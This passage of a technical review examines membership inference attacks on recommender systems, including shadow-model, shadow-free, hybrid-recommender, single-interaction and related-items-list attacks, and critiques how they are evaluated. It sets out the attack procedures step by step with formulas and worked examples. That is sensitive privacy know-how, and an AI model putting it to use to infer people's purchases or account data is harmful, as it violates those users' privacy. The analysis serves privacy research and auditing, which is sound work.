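Accuracy well below 50% is evidence that a classifier can distinguish members from non-members but labels them the wrong way round. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier using a BERT4Rec shadow trained on Ta-feng and an item-based target trained on Amazon Beauty. It labelled 64% of members and 98% of non-members as members. Its accuracy was 33%, so reversing every answer would give 67%. To discover that the answers should be reversed, the attacker would need to know already whether some people were members.

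The AUCs near 0.5 that Wang and colleagues reported for the original attack ought to show that the ranking itself had gone. There is some reason for doubt, because both teams tested six identical pairings of a shadow trained on Amazon Beauty with a target trained on MovieLens-1M:

| Shadow and target | Original attack: AUC (Wang) | Original attack: accuracy (Chi) | Debiased attack: AUC (Wang) | Debiased attack: accuracy (Chi) |
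|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec, Caser | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.730 | 0.930 |
| GRU4Rec, Caser | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Caser, BERT4Rec | 0.491 | 0.493 | 0.609 | 0.868 |
| GRU4Rec, BERT4Rec | 0.395 | 0.403 | 0.509 | 0.340 |
| BERT4Rec, GRU4Rec | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.809 | 0.884 |
| Caser, GRU4Rec | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.940 | 0.950 |

For the original attack, the AUC and the accuracy are almost equal in five of the six rows. They measure different things and need not agree so closely, although both are 0.5 when there is no signal. The AUC may have been computed from the classifier's yes-or-no labels instead of its probabilities. It would then equal the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, which is also the accuracy when the two groups are the same size, and it would not measure performance at other cut-offs. This is conjecture, since Wang and colleagues define the AUC in the usual way and the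 match is looser when the datasets swap roles, with 0.497 against 0.890 in one case. The debiased columns show that the method's results can change a great deal from one team's run to another's.

Better evidence comes from *Reference Recommendation Based Membership Inference Attack Against Hybrid-Based Recommender Systems* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They ran both shadow attacks against recommenders that also use personal details such as age and occupation. The shadow recommender used a different algorithm from the target's and data from a different field. On one MovieLens-1M target, the original attack, by Zhang and colleagues, had an accuracy of 49.95%. But at a cut-off that flagged 1% of non-members, it flagged 24.6% of members, when guessing would flag 1%. Across the four targets, the share of members flagged at that cut-off ranged from 3.2% to 25.1% for the original attack and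 from 1.3% to 24.0% for the debiased one.

So an attack can seem no better than chance and still identify a quarter of the members with few false accusations. The researchers could find the right cut-off because they knew who the members were. A real attacker would need another method, perhaps opening some accounts before the target is next trained and others afterward, then comparing their scores. Mismatch makes the shadow attack unreliable, but a provider shouldn't rely on that mismatch for protection.

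### From a whole history to a single purchase

All the attacks so far require the person's history and reveal only whether that history was in the training data. In 2024, *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack against Recommender Systems with Long-tailed Distribution* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues) introduced MINER, which tests whether a single interaction, between a person and an item the attacker picks, was in the training data. The attacker needs the person's recommendation list but not their history, so a correct answer could reveal a purchase the attacker did not know about.

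MINER also needs a shadow recommender. The attacker trains it on lists collected from the target, some public interactions (possibly from another field), and a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts about items, such as who wrote a book. The shadow recommender supplies item vectors, especially for rare items, since interactions alone contain little information about them.

The attacker then measures the distance between the candidate item and each item on the person's list in four ways, and divides each distance by log₂(rank + 1). The divisor is 1 for the top item, 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third. In the film example, Ana's list is Howl, then Roses. With straight-line distance, Crypt scores 0.27 and 0.85 against those two films, and Paris scores 1.15 and 0.24. Ana has watched Crypt, which is close to the top recommendation, and hasn't watched Paris, which is close only to the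 second. A classifier learns from the shadow how to weigh these scores. It has two branches, one trained on items in their natural proportions and the other on a sample with a larger share of rare items, because most interactions involve a few popular items and the rare items can be more sensitive.

Zhong and colleagues tested MINER on books, music and local businesses, using three recommenders that rely on knowledge graphs. On the book data, with a shadow from the same source, MINER's accuracy was 81% to 82%, and 76% to 78% for rare items. An adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' attack was only 52% to 61% accurate on the rare items. Changing the shadow's data reduced MINER's accuracy much less than that of Zhang and colleagues' attack, and it stayed between 76.5% and 81.0%. But the shadow and target used the same algorithm in those tests, and the earlier attacks became erratic when both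 the data and the algorithm differed. With lists of 20 recommendations, MINER was still at least 75% accurate.

These accuracies come from a test in which half of the pairs were real interactions, a far higher share than an attacker would face. At an FPR of 5%, MINER found only 15% to 17% of the real interactions. The book dataset has 24,915 books and an average of about 10 interactions per user, so at those rates an attacker who tested every book for one person would flag one or two correctly and about 1,250 wrongly. MINER is therefore more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for reconstructing a person's history, and even then a positive result is weak evidence unless the suspicion was already strong.

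The false interactions in the test were random pairs, such as a person and a book they had shown no interest in, so MINER's success may come partly from recognising people's taste. He and colleagues point out that such an attack should establish whether a record was used in training, which is different from whether the person ever chose the item.

*RecPS* (He, Gu and Chen, 2025) describes a stronger attack on single interactions, but it requires the target's probability for the exact person and item in question, which a top-K list does not contain. The attacker trains about 500 shadow models with the target's architecture to learn what probabilities such a model gives to interactions it did not train on. If the target's probability for an interaction is unusually high by that standard, the interaction was probably in the training data. This likelihood-ratio attack had an AUC above 0.9 on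 all three datasets and both recommenders. At low false positive rates, it was much better than a version of MINER adapted to recommenders without knowledge graphs. He, Gu and Chen designed the attack so that a model's owner could measure the risk to each user.

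## Can it be done with no imitation model and no knowledge of the training data?

Attacks that rely on a shadow recommender become unreliable when it differs from the target. In 2024, Chi and colleagues described an attack that needs no shadow recommender, so the attacker doesn't have to find shadow data or guess the target's algorithm. The attacker opens an account on the target itself, leaves it empty, and treats its recommendations as an example of what the service shows a non-member.

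The attack assumes that a recommender personalises recommendations for people whose histories it has used and shows everyone else popular items. If a fan of Marvel films gets more Marvel films, the service has probably used that person's history. If the fan gets the same films as an account with no history, it probably hasn't.

### Two distances

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker opens an empty account and records its recommendations, which stand for the popular items.
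2. The attacker obtains the target person's recommendation list.
3. Using item vectors from a table of ratings, as in the shadow attack, the attacker averages the vectors of the popular items (p), of the person's history (h) and of the person's list (t).
4. The attacker measures how far the list lies from each of the other two averages.

The two distances are

α₁ = ‖p − t‖ and α₂ = ‖h − t‖

where ‖ ‖ means straight-line distance. If α₁ is greater than α₂, the list is closer to the history than to the popular items, and the attacker calls the person a member.

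Suppose the popular items average (1, 0) and one member's history averages (0, 1). The service recommends items similar to that history, and they average (0.2, 0.9). Then α₁ is √(0.8² + 0.9²), or 1.20, and α₂ is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.22, so the attack correctly classifies this person as a member.

Another member mostly watches what everyone else watches. This person's history averages (0.9, 0.1) and the list averages (0.97, 0.02). α₁ is then 0.04 and α₂ is 0.11, so the rule wrongly classifies this person as a non-member. The rule should therefore expose people with unusual tastes more often than people with mainstream ones. This is a prediction, because Chi and colleagues did not break down their results by taste.

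The attack can also miss a member because popular items appear on their list. In the film example, Ana's top recommendation is Howl, which lies 0.23 from the average of Ana's history. An empty account would get one of two equally popular films, Fang or Roses, which lie 0.33 and 1.10 from Howl. With one film per list, the attack correctly identifies Ana as a member in either case. With two films, Ana gets Howl and Roses, and the empty account gets Fang and Roses. The shared film brings the averages of the two lists within 0.17 of each other, while the average of Ana's list is 0.78 from that of Ana's history, so the attack misses Ana.

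More generally, suppose a share s of a member's list has the same average as the popular items, and the rest has the same average as the member's history. The list's average then lies a fraction s of the way from the history's average to the popular items' average, and the attack finds the member only if s is less than one half.

If a non-member's list is identical to the empty account's, α₁ is zero. No distance can be less than zero, so the rule never flags this person.

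### Results on three datasets

Chi and colleagues tested the attack on film ratings (MovieLens-1M), Amazon Beauty reviews and Ta-feng grocery purchases, after removing users and items with fewer than five interactions. They gave existing users personalized recommendations and new users the most popular items. This setup suits an attack that looks for popular items. The table gives the share of members the attack found, with the false positive rate for MovieLens in a separate column. On the other two datasets, the false positive rate was zero for every recommender.

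| Target recommender | MovieLens-1M: TPR | MovieLens-1M: FPR | Amazon Beauty: TPR | Ta-feng: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 0.611 | 0.025 | 0.630 | 0.961 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.960 | 0.025 | 0.241 | 0.713 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.675 | 0.059 | 0.386 | 0.210 |
| Caser | 0.997 | 0.025 | 0.453 | 0.954 |
| GRU4Rec | 0.999 | 0.033 | 0.845 | 0.983 |

The attack found more than 95% of the members in six of the 15 tests and fewer than half in four. Reported accuracy ranged from 62.0% to 99.1%. In 14 of the tests, the accuracy matches what the two rates imply for equal numbers of members and non-members. For BERT4Rec on Ta-feng, the rates imply 60.5% but the paper reports 64.5%, so at least one of the figures is probably a misprint.

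The weak results depend on the dataset as well as the recommender. Against neural collaborative filtering, the attack found 96.0% of members on MovieLens and 24.1% on Amazon Beauty. Against the item-based recommender, MovieLens gave the lowest figure of the three datasets. This may be because some combinations of algorithm and data put more popular items on members' lists.

On Amazon Beauty and Ta-feng, everyone the attack labelled a member was one. A "non-member" label is much less informative. If half the people tested against neural collaborative filtering on Amazon Beauty were members, 43% of those labelled non-members would be members.

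If 100 out of 1,000 people were members, even the attack on GRU4Rec on MovieLens would correctly identify all 100 but also wrongly flag about 30 non-members.

The false positives on MovieLens mean that some non-members' lists must have differed from the empty account's, because the rule cannot flag anyone whose list is identical to it. Chi and colleagues do not explain why they differed. If every non-member did get exactly the empty account's list, an attacker could compare the two lists directly instead of calculating distances, because any difference would reveal a member. That would require neither the person's history nor any item vectors, and it would catch many of the members that the distance rule misses. The low figures in the table therefore don't show that a provider that treats newcomers this way is safe.

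### Comparison with the shadow attacks

Chi and colleagues gave each of the older attacks two mismatched shadow recommenders per target. The shadow-free attack was more accurate than every shadow result in 12 of the 15 tests, and the debiased attack beat it in the other three:

| Target | Shadow-free: accuracy | Shadow-free: FPR | Debiased attack: accuracy | Debiased attack: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
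| BERT4Rec, MovieLens-1M | 80.8% | 5.9% | 86.8% | 26.6% |
| Caser, Amazon Beauty | 72.7% | 0% | 91.6% | 12.0% |
| Neural collaborative filtering, Ta-feng | 85.6% | 0% | 94.7% | 9.9% |

The paper's claim that the shadow-free attack was the most accurate in every MovieLens test does not hold for the first row. In all three cases, though, the debiased attack made many more false accusations. The table also uses the better of two shadow recommenders for each target, which a real attacker would have trouble identifying.

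Chi and colleagues call their attack far better than the shadow attacks, whereas He and colleagues call its performance comparable. The difference depends largely on how good a shadow the attacker can build. Chi and colleagues credit the original shadow attack with nearly 100% accuracy against an item-based recommender on MovieLens-1M when the shadow matched the target. Their own attack reached 79.3% on that kind of target. The two figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the original attack is the better choice for an attacker with a closely matched shadow, and the shadow-free attack for an attacker without one.

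It is also quick, averaging 3.7 seconds of computation, compared with 128.8 seconds for the original shadow attack and 9,760 seconds, or about 2 hours and 43 minutes, for the debiased one. Each average covers five tests, but not the same five for each attack, so the ratios are rough. The original shadow attack's two minutes would hardly deter anyone. An attacker saves more by not having to search for suitable shadow data, and these times don't include that search.

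Short recommendation lists offer little protection. Against GRU4Rec on MovieLens, accuracy stayed above 97.5% for every list length from 10 to 100 items and fell slightly as the lists grew. Chi and colleagues suggest this may be because longer lists bring more popular items into members' recommendations, as happened to Ana. The original shadow attack, by contrast, did much worse with 20 items than with 100. The length of the item vectors also made little difference. Against GRU4Rec on Ta-feng, accuracy was above 98% for vectors of 10 to 100 numbers. Both tests used a recommender on which the attack was already nearly perfect, so they don't show whether its weaker results are as stable.

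### What the attacker still needs

The attacker still needs the person's history, a sight of the person's list and a ratings dataset for the item vectors.

The experiments built the item vectors from especially convenient data, which came from the same source as the target's. According to the appendix, Chi and colleagues split each dataset into three separate parts, for the shadow recommender, the target and the item vectors. The shadow-free attack doesn't use the first part but does need the third. The item vectors therefore came from other MovieLens ratings in the MovieLens tests and from other Ta-feng purchases in the Ta-feng tests.

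Vectors from another source could change the answers. Take popular items at (1, 0), a history at (0, 1) and a list at (0.6, 0.7). The list is 0.81 from the popular items and 0.67 from the history, so the answer is "member". Now suppose the first coordinate separates items twice as strongly in a different ratings dataset, so every first coordinate doubles. The distances become 1.06 and 1.24, and the answer changes to "non-member", although the person, the history and the list are the same. Multiplying both coordinates by the same factor would not change the answer, because the rule depends only on which distance is greater. In clear cases, such as the list at (0.2, 0.9), the answer can stay the same even when the vectors are distorted a good deal.

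He and colleagues consider a separate item dataset a mild and realistic requirement, since item descriptions are easy to find on platforms and in public catalogues. But Chi and colleagues' attack uses ratings, and they did not test vectors made from descriptions. Ratings are easier to find for films than for one supermarket's groceries.

The empty account is the easiest part to obtain. Netflix, for example, asks new customers to choose a few titles they like, but anyone who skips this step starts with "a diverse and popular set of titles". That roughly fits the attack's assumption, although a set chosen partly for diversity may differ from a list of the most-watched titles.

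Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their attack depends on the target giving new users popular items, an assumption that He and colleagues call brittle.

### When newcomers get personal lists too

Some services ask newcomers for personal details and use them to make the first recommendations. A hybrid recommender combines these details with people's histories. A 15-year-old student and a retired doctor then get different lists even when both accounts are empty, so the attacker has no single popular list to use as a comparison.

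In 2026, Chi and colleagues published an attack on hybrid recommenders that replaces the popular list with a personal one. The attacker makes two requests:

1. A request with the person's history and attributes returns the target recommendation.
2. A request with only the attributes returns the reference recommendation, which shows what the service would suggest to a newcomer with the same personal details.

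The attacker again averages the item vectors. With t for the target recommendation, h for the history and r for the reference recommendation, the score is

ρ = ‖t − h‖ / ‖t − r‖

A score below 1 means "member". Suppose a person's history averages (0, 1) and their reference recommendation averages (0.6, 0.4). If the target recommendation averages (0.1, 0.8), it lies 0.22 from the history and 0.64 from the reference. The score is 0.22 / 0.64, or about 0.35, so the answer is "member". If the target recommendation averages (0.5, 0.5), the distances are 0.71 and 0.14. The score is then about 5, so the answer is "non-member".

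A ratio is below 1 exactly when its numerator is smaller than its denominator, so this is the earlier rule with the reference recommendation replacing the popular items. The paper describes the shadow-free attack as the special case in which everyone has the same reference. The new attack therefore requires a separate reference for each person, and the person's attributes as well as their history.

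Any advantage the ratio has over a plain distance has to come from the personal reference, which accounts for how far each person's history lies from what a similar newcomer would see. Chi and colleagues also argue that the ratio separates members from non-members better because it changes more and more steeply as the target recommendation approaches the reference. They express the distance from the history as a fraction x of its maximum and show that the score behaves like x/(1 − x). But this function always increases with x, so it stretches the gaps between people's scores without changing their order. Any cut-off on the score therefore has an equivalent cut-off on x that flags the same people, and the curve by itself cannot improve the attack.

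The experiments used two hybrid recommenders designed for users without histories, DropoutNet and Heater, on MovieLens-1M and the smaller MovieLens-100K. The users' attributes were age, gender, occupation and postcode. The results are averages over five runs.

| Target recommender | Dataset | Correct answers with a cut-off of 1 | Members found at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DropoutNet | MovieLens-1M | 93.4% | 99.8% |
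| DropoutNet | MovieLens-100K | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| Heater | MovieLens-1M | 83.8% | 97.8% |
| Heater | MovieLens-100K | 75.2% | 56.1% |

On the same targets, the two shadow attacks, again with mismatched shadows, were correct between 49.2% and 55.4% of the time. At a false positive rate of 1%, they found at most about a quarter of the members.

Chi and colleagues' results show that the fixed cut-off of 1 can be a poor choice, although they present it as an advantage because the attacker doesn't have to choose one. Against Heater on MovieLens-1M, the cut-off that flagged 1% of non-members found 97.8% of members, so it labelled at least 97.8% of people correctly, while the cut-off of 1 labelled 83.8% correctly. Against Heater on MovieLens-100K, the fixed cut-off missed about half the members. A provider that tested only the fixed cut-off could badly underestimate its risk, although an attacker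 could not easily find a better cut-off.

The paper doesn't measure how much the personal reference helps. Chi and colleagues rule out the shadow-free attack for hybrid recommenders because newcomers' lists vary, and they compare the new attack only with the shadow attacks. They could have tested a single reference, such as the list for an account with typical attributes, or an average over many empty accounts. Since they didn't, it remains possible that the simpler attack also works on these targets, perhaps less well.

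List length again had a small effect, but this time longer lists made the attack more accurate. Against DropoutNet on MovieLens-100K, it was correct less than 90% of the time with 10 recommendations and more than 90% of the time with 100. The attack took 10.4 seconds on average, while the original shadow attack took 973.3 seconds and the debiased one took 38,550 seconds, or almost 11 hours.

On a real service, the reference recommendation would be easier to obtain than the target recommendation. Someone who knows Ana's age, gender, occupation and postcode could enter them into a new account and watch nothing. To get the target recommendation in the paper, the attacker submits Ana's history and attributes to the recommender. But on a real service, a new account with the same details and history could get a personal list whether or not Ana was a member.

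## Do these attacks detect training data, or only personalisation?

In the main experiments on membership inference, the researchers set up the recommenders to give members personalised lists and non-members the most popular items. An attack can therefore score almost perfectly by detecting which lists are personalised. A personalised list reveals that someone was in the training data only if the service gives such lists to members alone, and many real services give them to other people too.

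### How the experiments define a non-member

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the non-members also had histories of at least 20 items. The attack used those histories in its difference vectors, but the recommender never received them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the clear separation between the groups to the different recommendation methods.

Their test of a defence shows how much the attack relied on the popular list. They gave non-members a random tenth of a larger pool of popular items and changed nothing for members. Against the latent factor model, the attack's AUC fell from between 0.775 and 0.871 on the three datasets to between 0.500 and 0.513. The attack could no longer tell the groups apart, even though any trace of training in the members' lists was still there. Against the item-based recommender on the music data, the AUC fell only from 0.926 to 0.812. That remaining success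 need not come from a trace of training, because random popular items are still less personal than a member's list.

Wang and colleagues instead call overfitting the main reason membership inference is possible, since a model tends to perform better on its training data. A 2024 result counts against this. Chi and colleagues measured the ranking quality of a BERT4Rec recommender on MovieLens-1M, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and got 0.983 on training data and 0.981 on test data. The model showed almost no overfitting, yet their attack found 67.5% of its members at a false positive rate of 5.9%. This evidence is limited, because an average can hide a few memorised histories, and scores so close to 1 are unusual and suggest an easy test.

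By 2026, Chi and colleagues were themselves objecting that the earlier attacks' effectiveness "mainly stems from the employment of two recommendation algorithms", and that the setup implies that the recommender knows who its members are. They also pointed out that an existing customer can be a non-member, for instance after opting out of data collection.

### A personal list without training

Finn joined the film service after training and watched Paris. The service uses Finn's history to make recommendations, and its top recommendation is Roses. Suppose an empty account gets Fang, the popular film. With the item vectors used earlier, Roses lies 0.37 from Paris and 1.35 from Fang. Because the recommendation is closer to Finn's history than to the popular film, the shadow-free attack wrongly classifies Finn as a member. It would give the same answer if the service had trained on Finn's data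 and still recommended Roses.

The opposite comparison keeps the person fixed and changes the training data. Train the item-based recommender without Ana's row, then supply Ana's history of Crypt and Fang when requesting a list:

| | Howl | Roses | Paris | Vows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's scores, trained with Ana | 1.32 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's scores, trained without Ana | 1.71 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

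The top-2 list is Howl, then Roses, in both cases. An attacker who sees only this list cannot tell whether Ana was a member, however good their classifier is, but someone who saw the scores and knew the other users' records could. In a larger system, removing one person may change some lists, but an attacker has to distinguish that change from the effects of everything else that influences the ranking.

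The attack on hybrid recommenders doesn't clearly avoid the problem, because it still relies on a non-member's list staying close to the reference recommendation. In the test of DropoutNet on MovieLens-1M, every non-member's list stayed close. If the recommender had used the non-members' histories as it used the members', many of those lists should have moved towards the histories, as Finn's did. Chi and colleagues do not explain how they chose the non-members or which histories went into those users' lists. The attack may therefore be detecting whether the recommender used a history at all.

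The older shadow attacks had poor accuracy on hybrid recommenders, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that the difference between members and non-members had shrunk. But the shadow recommenders in that test were trained on data from a job-recommendation contest and imitated the target badly, which could explain the result instead.

### Why detecting personalisation can still matter

Learning that a service holds and uses someone's history can itself breach their privacy. If a recommender for treatment plans gave someone a personalised list, that would suggest they are a patient, even if the service had used their records only to produce the list and not for training. In these experiments, though, the attacker already has the person's history, so they learn only that this service has it too.

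Some deployed services start by recommending popular items to newcomers, which Chi and colleagues call a mainstream solution. But if the service responds to new clicks immediately, as Google's does, a person may get a personalised list only because they have clicked on something. If a service can't personalise a list until it has retrained on the person's records, only people in the training data get personalised lists, so the attacks detect both personalisation and membership.

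The difference matters most to someone auditing a company. Suppose Ana has refused to let the film service train on her records, and an attack labels her a member. The service can reply that it looks up her history when she visits but does not train on it. Deleting that history would end the personalised lists but would not remove anything a model had already learned from it.

The published results therefore support different claims:

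| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Shadow and shadow-free attacks, with popular items for non-members | A list can show whether a service is using a person's history |
| The attack on hybrid recommenders by Chi and colleagues | A list can show a difference between members and the chosen non-members, possibly because only the members' histories were used |
| MINER, which compares real interactions with random pairs | A list can help separate a person's real interactions from random ones, through taste, training or both |
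| The likelihood-ratio attack by He, Gu and Chen | Training on an interaction can leave a trace in the model's probabilities, which a top-K list does not show |

### Other causes of a false signal

A recommender learns about each person partly from other people's data. He et al. note that two users with similar interests may get similar lists even when the model trained on only one of them. Popular items can also appear on anyone's list. A person with common tastes may therefore look like a member of the training data when thousands of similar people are in it.

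Retraining makes membership depend on the date. If the model is retrained every weekend, someone who joins on Tuesday may be a non-member until then and a member afterwards. An attacker who collects the empty account's list before a retraining and the target's list after it may also mistake a general change in the model for a difference between the two accounts.

Business rules can also change the attack's result. Suppose the popular items average (1, 0), a member's history averages (0, 1) and the member's recommendation list averages (0.4, 0.6). The list is 0.85 from the popular items and 0.57 from the history, so the shadow-free attack correctly classifies the person as a member. If the service then replaces three items in every list of ten with promotions that average (1, 0), and the other seven keep their old average, the member's list moves to (0.58, 0.42). It is now 0.59 from the popular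 items and 0.82 from the history, so the attack wrongly classifies the person as a non-member.

Some variation between recommendation lists is random. A service may insert little-known items to see who likes them, and a neural recommender retrained on the same data from different random starting values can produce different lists. An attacker can measure some of this variation by opening several empty accounts and comparing their lists. If those lists differ from one another, a difference between the target's list and any one of them is weaker evidence.

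Attacks on single interactions have further complications. Many recommenders train on a sample of the zeros in the table (negative sampling), so the pair "Ana, Paris" could influence the model as an example of something Ana hadn't watched. He and colleagues observe that a missing interaction doesn't prove dislike, because the service may never have shown the person the item. If Ana has watched Fang in three weeks, an attack on the pair "Ana, Fang" can't show which of those viewings was in the training data.

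### What a fair test would need

A fair test would serve the same history from models trained with and without it. He and colleagues propose this kind of comparison for single interactions, with controls for the person's preferences, the item's popularity and the influence of similar users. For whole histories, the test could work as follows:

1. The researchers take a group of users with histories and randomly choose half of them for training.
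2. They repeat the random choice many times and train a new model each time, so that every user is a member of some models and a non-member of others.
3. They give each model every user's full history when requesting a list, and apply the same business rules to everyone.
4. They train further models on identical data with different random starting numbers, to measure how much the lists vary by chance.
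5. They run the attack on the lists alone and report how many members it finds at a low false positive rate.

Random selection would make tastes and history lengths similar, on average, in the two groups. An attack that detected only personalisation would do no better than guessing, because everyone would get a personal list. No paper on the list-based attacks on whole histories described so far reports such a test. He et al. leave the interaction version to future research.

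The test would take far more computing than a single split of one dataset, but a business that rents a recommender could run a small version. The business controls the training data, so it could train one model with a group of customers and another without them, then send both models the same histories.

### How often is a "member" verdict right?

Even when an attack detects what it is meant to detect, the reliability of its answers depends on how many of the people tested are members. If a share π of them are members, the share of "member" verdicts that are correct is

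π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The attack by Chi and colleagues on GRU4Rec with MovieLens had a true positive rate of 0.999 and a false positive rate of 0.033. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, half of whom are members. The attack flags 4,995 members and 165 non-members, so a "member" verdict is right 97% of the time. If only one person in a hundred is a member, the attack flags about 100 members and 327 non-members, and the verdict is right 23% of the time.

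These figures assume that non-members get popular items. Suppose instead that one non-member in ten, like Finn, gets a personal list, and that the attack flags these people as often as it flags members. The false positive rate then rises to 13%. If one person in a hundred is a member, only 7% of the people the attack flags are members.

Membership is often likely before the attack begins. An attacker who can see someone's recommendations usually knows that the person has an account, and a service may train on nearly all its account holders. If 90% of the people tested are members, a "member" verdict at the original rates is right 99.6% of the time, but guessing "member" for everyone would be right 90% of the time. A "non-member" verdict would then be more informative, for instance as a check that an opt-out had worked.

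An attack that produces no false positives in a test can still have a false positive rate above zero. If that rate is f, the chance of seeing none among n independently chosen non-members is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on f of roughly 3/n, which is 3% for a test on 100 non-members and 0.3% for a test on 1,000.

Chi and colleagues report an FPR of 0.000 for every recommender on Amazon Beauty and Ta-feng, but not how many non-members they tested. Against GRU4Rec on Ta-feng, the attack found 98.3% of members. If one person in a hundred were a member, 77% of its "member" verdicts would be correct at a true FPR of 0.3%, but only about 25% at 3%. Testing more non-members would narrow this range only for non-members of the same kind, so adding people who all got the empty account's list would not show the FPR for people like Finn.

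Small datasets also make a low FPR hard to measure precisely. He and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 1% when the test is large enough. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users. If researchers divide them into three equal parts and then split the target's part evenly into members and non-members, there are about 1,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to one person. MovieLens-100K has only 943 users, so even 1% corresponds to fewer than ten people.

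### Are privacy attacks weaker in practice than in papers?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that most such attacks are less effective in the real world than the literature suggests. The argument is conceptual and covers machine learning in general, without discussing recommenders. It matters for policy because, according to Domingo-Ferrer, European regulation treats releasing a trained model as if it were about as risky as releasing the personal data it was trained on.

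In Domingo-Ferrer's example, Alice wants to know whether a model was trained on her neighbour Neil's record. She knows a few facts about him, such as his job and postcode, and uses an attack to learn that a matching record was in the training data. Unless the data covered the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same job and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data did cover everyone, Alice already knew without an attack that Neil was included. She could still try to learn his income, but the matching records would reveal it only if they all showed similar incomes.

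Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review that set four requirements for attacks on classifiers. The target should be competitively accurate and not overfitted, and the attack should give reliable answers without needing too much computation. None of the attacks in the review met all four.

Part of this argument applies well to recommenders. If a film service trains on all its customers, anyone who knows that Ana is a customer already knows that her data is in the training set. But the argument from deniability is weaker here. An attacker who opens Ana's account knows whose recommendations they are, and a long viewing history identifies a person far better than a job and a postcode. Ana can still plausibly deny that the service trained on her history, because it may have read the history only to produce her recommendations.

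Domingo-Ferrer's standard is also very demanding, since it requires an attacker to be able to draw an unequivocal conclusion. An employer or a relative might act on a conclusion that has only an 80% chance of being true. When an attack targets a single interaction, such as a purchase, the attacker doesn't need to infer a further attribute such as income, because the purchase itself may be sensitive. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals a disease if everyone in the training data has it, and that unusual records are easier to detect. An attack that performs poorly on average could therefore still expose the people with the most unusual histories.

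The shadow-free attack seems to nearly meet the review's four requirements. It takes seconds to run, produces few false positives on the tested data, and worked against a BERT4Rec model that showed little overfitting. But in that setup it reliably detects only whether a list is personalised, so it is not a clear counterexample to Domingo-Ferrer's claim about training data.

Domingo-Ferrer concludes that defences that severely reduce usefulness, such as differential privacy, may often be unnecessary. This is persuasive for membership in a general film service, where the harm is small and the attacker can often guess the answer. It is much less persuasive for a service whose users share a health condition, or for single purchases. The risk in those cases has not been fairly tested, so there is little basis for assuming it is low.

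### Tests on live services

The survey by He and colleagues describes no test of a membership attack on a live commercial recommender. In the evaluations it covers, researchers ran their own recommenders on public datasets, including film ratings, shop reviews, grocery purchases and music listening records. Researchers tested a different attack on live sites in 2011, using public lists of related items to infer individual interactions.

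A live membership test is difficult because outsiders don't know whose records the provider used for training. Researchers could create some accounts with invented histories before the service trains and others with matching histories afterwards, then request recommendations for both groups before it trains again. Unless the provider agreed to help, they would have to trust its description of when it trains and which records it includes.

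## Can public lists of related items give away one person's purchases?

Membership attacks usually need the target person's own recommendations, which a stranger can rarely see. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer et al., 2011) describes an attack that needs only public pages, with no fake accounts and no input to the recommender. It uses the lists that many shops put beside each product, such as "Customers who bought this item also bought". The attacker watches the lists beside items the person is known to have bought, and infers a new purchase when another item rises in several of them at once.

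This attack is also less likely to confuse a person's taste with evidence about their data, because it looks for a change that the purchase itself causes. A guess based on taste would be the same whether or not the person bought the item. According to Calandrino and colleagues, the attack works best when nobody else resembles the target, and it fails if the target is not in the data, even if many similar people are. It can also show roughly when a purchase was made.

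### Four lists and one new purchase

Chen, Xie and Lakshmanan (2014), in *Thwarting Passive Privacy Attacks in Collaborative Filtering*, give an example in which an attacker knows from conversation that Alice has bought items 2, 3, 7 and 8. The attacker wants to know whether she has also bought item 6, which is sensitive, and saves those four items' public lists of related items at two different times.

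| List beside | Before | After | Change in item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 | 7, 8, 3 | 8, 7, 6 | Enters in third place |
| Item 3 | 8, 2, 6 | 6, 8, 2 | Rises from third to first |
| Item 7 | 8, 2, 5 | 8, 6, 2 | Enters in second place |
| Item 8 | 7, 2, 5 | 7, 6, 2 | Enters in second place |

The simplest scoring rule counts the lists in which an item has appeared or moved up. Item 6 scores 4. Item 8 also rose in the list beside item 2, but the attacker ignores it because they already knew Alice had it. If the threshold is three lists, the attacker concludes that Alice has bought item 6. A lower threshold produces more inferences, and more of them are wrong.

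Someone other than Alice may have caused the change. In this example, one other user has also rated all five items. The attacker is still right about Alice, because everyone who has the four known items also has item 6. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the risk as the share of people with the known items who also have the suspected one, which here is two out of two. If only one of ten people with the four known items had item 6, the same conclusion about any one of them would have a 10% chance of being right.

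### Why obscure items give more away

Suppose a shop ranks related items by cosine similarity. One book has 20 buyers, another has 30, and two people have bought both, so the similarity is 2/√(20×30), or 0.082. If one of the 20 now buys the second book, the similarity rises by almost half, to 3/√(20×31), or 0.120, which could easily move the book up a list. If two bestsellers have 200,000 and 300,000 buyers, and 20,000 people have bought both, the similarity is also 0.082, but one more shared buyer raises it by only about 0.005%.

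A good scoring rule should therefore give more weight to the related-items lists of obscure items, and to combinations of known items that few people share. Calandrino and colleagues give the example of the first two seasons of *The Office*. Most people who watch one season watch the other, so a film that moves up in both seasons' lists reveals little more than a film that moves up in one. People with interests in unrelated genres are more exposed, because fewer others share their combination of items.

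Longer lists can also reveal more. A single purchase is unlikely to move the items at the top, which have strong ties to the product, but it can easily reorder those near the bottom.

### When a site publishes exact numbers

Some sites have published more than ranked lists. Hunch, a website that recommended things based on people's answers to multiple-choice questions, let anyone download the covariance between any two answers. If a share pᵢ of users have item i, a share pₜ have item t and a share pᵢₜ have both, the covariance is

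pᵢₜ − pᵢpₜ

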